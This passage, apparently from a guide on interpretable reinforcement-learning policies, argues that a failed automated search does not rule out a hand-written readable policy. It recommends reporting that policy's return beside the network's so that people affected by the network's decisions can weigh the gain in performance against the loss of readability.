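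Failure at the first three steps shows only that these methods didn't find a good readable policy. Someone who knows the task may still be able to write one by hand, as with the LunarLander controller, so it is worth asking. If the network still performs better, its documentation should give the best readable policy's return next to the network's, so that the people affected by its decisions can see how much performance they gain by accepting a policy they can't read.
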